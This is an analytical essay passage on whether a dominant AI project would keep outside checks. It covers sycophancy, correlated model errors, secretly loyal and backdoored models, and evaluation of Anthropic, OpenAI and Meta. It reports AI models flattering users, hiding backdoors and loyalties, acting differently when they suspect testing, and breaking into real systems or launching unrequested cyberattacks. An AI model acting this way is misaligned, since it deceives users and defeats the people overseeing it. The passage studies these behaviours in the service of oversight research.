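The way a leader checks advice can also encourage flattery. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones the company advertises. An honest AI combines its evidence with what the user already believes, and gives more weight to better evidence.

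For example, a leader might expect a project to take 10 months while the AI's evidence points to 20. If that evidence deserves the same weight as the leader's belief, the honest answer is 15. A model with much better evidence might answer 19, so the weaker model can look more reliable by exaggerating to 17. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggerating remains the best policy when the leader checks all answers equally often. But if the leader mostly checks surprising answers, a model can avoid scrutiny by staying close to 10, and its best policy may be to say 13.

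If a leader called in outsiders only when his AI told him something unwelcome, his engineers would have a reason to train it to agree with him, because they would want it to look reliable. He would do better to have reviewers examine a random sample of the advice, including advice he liked. In the theoretical model, this leaves some exaggeration, but more frequent checks reduce it. The model assumes that whoever trains the AI cares only about its reputation, which may not hold for every team.

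### How many independent opinions several AI models provide

A leader might try to make up for one adviser's faults by consulting many. This works well when advisers make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

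k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 for the nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People share mistakes too, but Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent votes. Most of the models were old when the study appeared, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or other tasks.

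Legal questions produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right, as an outside lawyer might have.

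Buying advice from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two reviewers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20%, as the leader and reviewer in an earlier example did with bad plans, 4% of false claims are accepted by both when their errors are independent, and 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.36 between models from the same family, using one method of reading their judgements. Pairing models from different families lowered it to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, pairing models from different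 families raised this share slightly.

Another test for shared mistakes needs no answer key. Someone asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. A leader could use this test on questions he couldn't answer himself, but it would miss any error that the models made consistently.

The same formula also supports the best argument for replacing outside reviewers with AI. If two reviewers must both approve a claim, they can never accept more false claims than the better one would alone. If AI accepted only one bad plan in a thousand, an outside reviewer could prevent at most that one, however independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, though they also make fewer errors. Human reviewers may therefore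 add less and less as AI improves, especially if they consult the same AI before giving their opinion.

The leader would still need to know how often his AI was wrong about decisions that could ruin him. Such decisions are rare, so he would have few past cases to judge it by. Tests may not reveal the error rate either, because advanced models often suspect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also raises this general problem.

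### Finding out whom the AI serves

So far we have assumed that the AI is trying to help the leader. It might instead be secretly loyal to an ambitious deputy or a foreign government, or have aims of its own that nobody intended. It could still give excellent advice for years. Consulting more copies of the AI would not help, since they would all have the same loyalty or aims. The leader also could not rely on the AI's opinion about whether the AI itself needed an audit.

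Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread. Once AI does the research, a saboteur would have to order only one generation of systems to build the loyalty into the next, which would then build it into the one after that. By the time the project runs an army, the compromised systems may control it.

Small-scale experiments show that AI models can be trained to hide behaviour and goals. *Conflict of Interest*, an essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the American think tank FAI, describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked auditors to find it. The auditors with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only ask it questions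 did not.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports a similar result from Lamerton and Roger, who trained models to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Auditors who questioned the models directly never discovered the loyalty, even when they knew roughly what to look for. A model can also favour someone without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this behaviour.

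A leader therefore has good reason to want an audit by people who did not build the system and who can examine its weights and training data. He would want it even if no outsider could hurt him, because a disloyal AI could take everything he has. Of the selfish reasons for independent review, this is probably the one that dominance weakens least.

AI from other companies could do part of the independent review. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that one saboteur is unlikely to have compromised every company, so a government could have Claude, Gemini and GPT check one another. Rival models are more useful against sabotage than against ordinary mistakes, which they tend to share. But the essay also says it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest. A dominant project with such a lead would have no equally capable AI from elsewhere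 to check its own.

AI auditing tools can be compromised, so they need checking too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a finding that 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a system that screens for dangerous requests. It recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the AI being evaluated. A project that used its own AI to write its auditing software would go against this advice.

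### Outside auditors or rival internal teams

The leader might not need outsiders to audit the AI. He could have one internal team build it and another audit it, and reward the second team for finding problems. Forethought prefers independent third parties because they have fewer conflicts of interest. But if a company refuses to give them full access, it suggests that internal teams could do the deeper audits and outsiders could do more limited ones.

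The leader would have his own reason to prefer the internal team. Dillingham and colleagues argue that the American executive branch has every incentive to detect AI that favours a company or a foreign power, but none to look for AI that favours the executive branch itself. The leader of an AGI project is in the same position. He wants to know whether the AI is loyal to his deputy, but he has a reason to avoid an outside auditor, who might also report that the AI is loyal only to him.

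Outsiders could also be saboteurs. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the same essay, warns that the access an evaluator needs to check a model could also let someone shape it. The project could reduce this danger by making auditors work on its premises, as embedded evaluators would, with a copy of the model they couldn't change.

Whether a leader would keep outside reviewers depends largely on how senior the members of a conspiracy might be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the AI is secretly disloyal, and that this would do the leader 400 units of harm, so his expected loss is 8. An internal team that finds half of such cases reduces that loss by 4. Outsiders who find half of the rest reduce it by another 2, so he will do without them if the delay and exposure they cause do him 2.5 units of harm. But senior executives are among the people best placed to plant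 a secret loyalty in the AI, and they may also control the internal team. If half the possible saboteurs control it, the team finds only a quarter of the cases and reduces the loss by 2. The outsiders then reduce it by 3, which is more than the harm they cause, so he would keep them.

Executives who distrust one another may agree to outside auditors, since each would suspect an internal team that reported to another. But an executive who had already secured the AI's loyalty would oppose any audit that could reveal that loyalty.

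Even a leader who hired outsiders would need them only as advisers. They could report to him in private, and he could then retrain the AI or dismiss whoever had tampered with it. This argument gives him no reason to publish their findings or let them block his orders.

### If the leader could verify loyalty

This reason for outside review would mostly disappear if the leader could reliably verify whom an AI served. Researchers have some reason to think that sabotage, at least, will become easier to detect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that auditors should treat only about 25 people as the likeliest beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, so they could test a model's attitude to each one. They could also read the instructions people had given to the AI researchers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that a specific beneficiary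 gives defenders a starting point. Neither method would reveal aims that the AI had developed on its own.

A project that kept building new systems would need to keep auditing them. If each new generation had a 1% chance of carrying a disloyalty that the auditors missed, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 generations would be about 18%. A project well ahead of its rivals could build new systems less often. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the model it had audited, as Forethought recommends, and check regularly that nobody had altered the model. A leader who was content with that model might then no longer need auditors.

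A reliable way to verify whom an AI serves would make the project's leader safer but could make everyone else less safe. As long as he can't be sure whom his AI serves, giving it command of an army is dangerous for him, and he has a reason to let other people examine it. Once he is sure, he can replace the remaining human soldiers and officials with AI. The same technique could show the public that the AI obeyed the law rather than him, but only if he let them use it.

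### Errors of fact and errors of aim

A perfectly loyal and truthful adviser would still leave *errors of aim*, or wanting the wrong thing, uncorrected. AI may become very good at catching *errors of fact*, which are false beliefs about the world, such as a belief that a war will end in a month. But a loyal adviser may faithfully help someone pursue the wrong aim. For example, better information would not have stopped Pope Innocent III from persecuting the Cathars, and might have helped him find them.

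Current AI seems weaker at choosing aims than at pursuing them. Chandra and colleagues observe that AI systems solve physics problems superbly but lack physicists' taste in choosing them. When asked for new problems, the systems focus on details that people might find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to an easier, equally interesting question when the first is too hard. Chandra and colleagues base this on their own experience and have not measured it. Scientific taste also differs from moral judgement, so this is only indirect evidence about how AI would advise a ruler.

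Sycophancy may be a greater obstacle. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which models flattered users more on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. A leader who asks an AI whether a dam will hold can eventually find out whether it was right, but if he asks whether he deserves to rule, no later event will prove that the AI was flattering him.

The project's leader could ask the AI to make the best case against his aims, or to predict whether he would regret them after hearing every objection. This might work well if he already had doubts. But an AI trained to serve his present wishes would have no reason to question his aims unprompted, and might treat his doubts as an obstacle to carrying out his instructions. Independent people can object without being asked, because they want different things.

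Yet a leader has little selfish reason to keep independent reviewers to catch errors of aim. Such an error adds to H, his own loss from a mistake, only if he would eventually regret it, and he will think that unlikely while he is committed to the aim. For example, if he would never regret demolishing a town, a reviewer who tried to stop him on behalf of its people would only be a nuisance to him.

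## What leading AI companies accept today

No AGI project is dominant yet, so the closest evidence comes from companies that are strong but still have rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all accepted limits beyond what the law required. All three still need staff, investors and tolerant governments, so they may keep a limit today for reasons that would no longer apply if they became dominant. The most informative cases are those in which keeping a limit began to hurt the company.

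### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside reviewers ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls them *embedded evaluators* and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They are to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

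Two developments had persuaded Amodei that AI companies should slow down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. And a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that evaluators would let outsiders verify that a company was keeping any promise to slow down.

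Anthropic gave a further reason when it announced the first appointments in October. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. An evaluator can see the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion about it.

The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk team. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the internal design of the models. Anthropic can't stop them from publishing, but it can remove information in agreed categories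 and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may tell the public how much access it had.

This check is advisory because the evaluators can expose a decision but can't stop it. The main burdens on Anthropic are the time its staff spend answering questions and the risk of leaks. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed part of an earlier risk report, Anthropic sent it 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 questions in two months. The risk of leaks is also real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

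Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it could disappoint Anthropic and still fund its work. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, has less freedom to do so because Anthropic pays for its work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

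### What METR's reviews changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it got this access. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the report's arguments were weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. The model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so the review came too late to influence its release. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion without that record.

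Anthropic gave METR a revised version of that report while the review was under way, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. Something similar happened in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but it didn't accept Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic planned changes to the report and METR updated its review to cover them, but the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still says that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

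The next risk report, in August, also concluded that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR agreed again, but 春夏冬 reports that METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. It recommended publishing four pieces of information that Anthropic had withheld and testing the whole monitoring system by attacking it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

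Anthropic was less open about how fast it was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying this at the company and interviewed employees about 15 times. They estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

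Outside access still revealed information that Anthropic's public report left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed its own early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low.

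These reviews helped Anthropic find mistakes, though none of them blocked a model. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

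Preparing for METR's review was enough to expose the gap, so METR didn't have to be cleverer than Anthropic to be useful. METR has also tested companies' defences directly. In March one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and found more.

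Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. He thinks it should at least request one next time.

### From a promise to pause to a two-week wait

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment restricted Anthropic little while the dangerous levels were far away. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer bound it to pause alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem. The total risk depends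 on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down by itself.

As powerful models came closer, the company stood to lose more by restraining itself (K in the comparison R + pH > K), and it dropped its promise. It kept and later expanded outside review, which requires it to sacrifice much less. One would expect this choice from a leader who values advice but doesn't want a rule that could take the company out of the race.

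In November Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this and other voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he would like to see in law. He suggests that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

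In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that waiting 14 days for each generation of models is absurdly short. He supposes that after six more generations, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop AI. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the policy would then gain only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days unless competitors do. By the same arithmetic, the longer wait would gain between about a year and a year and a half.

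The gain would probably be smaller than Häggström's figure, because Anthropic can keep doing research with its older models. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. Fourteen days of work with the old model would achieve as much as 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait would set the company back by a little over two days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the setback would be seven days. The wait therefore delays research only slightly now, but the delay would grow as AI took over more of the research, which is also when the wait would matter most.

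Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had made a greater sacrifice in its other delay, putting off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

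So the February rewrite doesn't mean that Anthropic will never slow down alone. But both delays are self-restraint by its leaders, who could shorten them at any time. They act as a check only as far as someone else can see a breach and object, as the embedded evaluators might. Anthropic also had a selfish reason for the delay, whether or not anyone else approved, because a company whose weights are stolen has paid to train a competitor's model.

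### Whether restraint attracts staff and customers

Amodei argues that restraint helps a company compete. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. Something similar "sometimes" happens with customers, he says. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

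If he is right, a practice that makes hiring easier adds to its cooperation value (R), and competitors have a selfish reason to copy it. But he gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how important the practice is. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, so a race towards them would not make AI safe enough, and the race to build superintelligence would continue.

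Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, restraint was a net loss for the company, at least in the short run, and it chose restraint out of conviction or in the hope of a later reward. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even though it loses by it, and sometimes doesn't.

The recruitment benefit also shrinks as a company needs fewer researchers. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. As that share grows, the company will lose less when a principled researcher goes elsewhere. Customers may remain important for longer, but most buy a model for what it can do, and they would have no comparable alternative if one project were far ahead.

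### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

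A company that expected to lose might keep this promise out of self-interest, but only if a competitor's success were almost as good for it as its own. Suppose OpenAI's leaders had a 30% chance of overtaking the other project and valued winning at 100. Suppose also that continuing to race would raise the chance of a disaster from 5% to 20%, and that a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. They would then do better by helping only if they valued the other project's success at more than about 62. Leaders who wanted AGI to benefit everyone might well value it that highly, but leaders who wanted power or profit probably would not.

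OpenAI has never invoked its Charter's promise to assist another project, although it now has close rivals. It would be hard to hold the company to the promise, because OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values and how close that project is to AGI. OpenAI issued a new statement of principles in April 2026, and it is unclear how much force the Charter's promise still has. OpenAI wrote both documents and can rewrite them. Such a promise would not constrain a dominant project anyway, since there would be no other project to assist.

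### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI has a stronger formal check in its ownership structure. It began as a nonprofit, which kept control when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can dismiss the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model. The Foundation initially owned about 26% of the shares, so its control comes from these rights rather than a majority stake.

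OpenAI didn't keep its nonprofit in control purely by choice. It had planned to weaken that control, but reversed course in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The attorneys general later obtained commitments that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. This check therefore depends on state officials who can go to court, and it would weaken if OpenAI became strong enough to ignore them.

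The people who hold this power may also be reluctant to use it. The Foundation and the company started with nearly identical boards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both. The nonprofit's board had tried to exercise its authority in November 2023 by dismissing Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many with a standing offer of a job at Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

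That episode complicates the idea that dependence on staff protects checks. OpenAI depended heavily on its employees, but they used their power to support the leader against the board. Many may have thought the board had acted badly, since it explained little. A sale of employees' shares was also at risk. If staff prefer the leader to the check, a company that enforces the check loses their cooperation.

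### A limit without a number

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

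They didn't give a number for the first limit or say who would enforce it. Leeson and Suarez's first condition for a lasting limit on a ruler was that everyone must be able to tell when the ruler has crossed it, and nobody can yet tell when this limit has been crossed. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

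A shared limit appeals to a company in a race because it slows the others too. If every company waits six weeks, none of them loses its place. A company already far ahead would gain little from slowing competitors who were unlikely to catch up anyway, so it would need another reason to accept the limit, such as fear of its own AI.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a check with binding power. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. The resulting Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, consists of outsiders such as lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022, so it can't immediately cut off the board's funding over a ruling it dislikes.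 But the trust will eventually need more money, and Meta decides whether to provide it.

Meta must carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. It only has to consider and answer the board's advice on general policy. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and advised it to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

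A larger test came in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. Trump and other Republicans had long accused the company of censorship, so keeping the old rules had become politically risky. The board had no power to block the change. In April it criticised Meta for announcing the new policies hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. On the same day it overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts from the 2024 riots in Britain.

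Meta's Oversight Board survived and kept its authority over single posts, while Meta rewrote the rules for billions of users without the board's consent. A ruling on one post does Meta almost no harm and lets it shift blame for a controversial decision to the board. An AGI project could similarly let outsiders overrule the AI's treatment of individual users while keeping every decision about what to build and whom the AI obeys.

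### Which benefits would outlast competition

The benefits that companies name for these limits depend on outsiders to very different degrees.

| Limit | Who can remove it | Does it bind? | Benefit the company names | Whom that benefit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, once its contracts allow | No, but they can publish | Public accountability, and proof that it keeps its promises | Mostly regulators and rivals; finding mistakes depends on none of them |
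| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Only by its own promise | A first step towards a speed limit for the industry | Regulators and rivals |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Anthropic | No | Safer weights and better alignment | Security partly on rivals; alignment on nobody |
| OpenAI's promise to assist another project | OpenAI | Only by its own promise | Avoiding an unsafe race | Rivals |
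| OpenAI Foundation's control | The Foundation and company together, under the eye of two attorneys general | Yes | Keeping the company to its mission | Regulators, and staff who accept the board's decisions |
| OpenAI's proposed shared limits | Nobody has adopted them | Not yet | Safeguards that keep up with AI, and human control | Mostly rivals |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, by not renewing its funding | On single cases only | Fairer decisions that Meta does not make alone | Users and regulators |

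In practice, only two of these limits let a separate body bind a company. State officials back one of them, and the other covers decisions that have little effect on the company's power. This is consistent with the evidence from dictators and boards that leaders accept advice much more readily than vetoes.

Finding mistakes is the selfish benefit most likely to remain once a project is dominant. A project with no rivals would still want to hear about the transcripts its own search had missed. It might even show evaluators more than Anthropic does now, because it would no longer fear helping other developers, and a six-week delay would not let them catch up. But it could forbid the evaluators from publishing, since it would no longer need to reassure governments, customers or the public.

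It's impossible to tell from a company's conduct today whether its leaders would keep a check once they could drop it. Leaders would invite METR in today whether they believed in outside review or only needed to look trustworthy, just as any leader in Myerson's model accepts a court before the battle. The companies are also acting under the threat of new laws. Anthropic published its November pledges less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and its new investors may value a reputation for caution or press it to stop waiting.

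The record is also very short. Anthropic's evaluators have had their new access for less than two months, and they haven't yet had to publish a finding that would make the company lose a major product. The February rewrite and Meta's change of policy are better evidence of how companies act under pressure. In both cases, the company kept a form of outside review but freed itself from a larger constraint, even though it was still far from being able to ignore everyone else.
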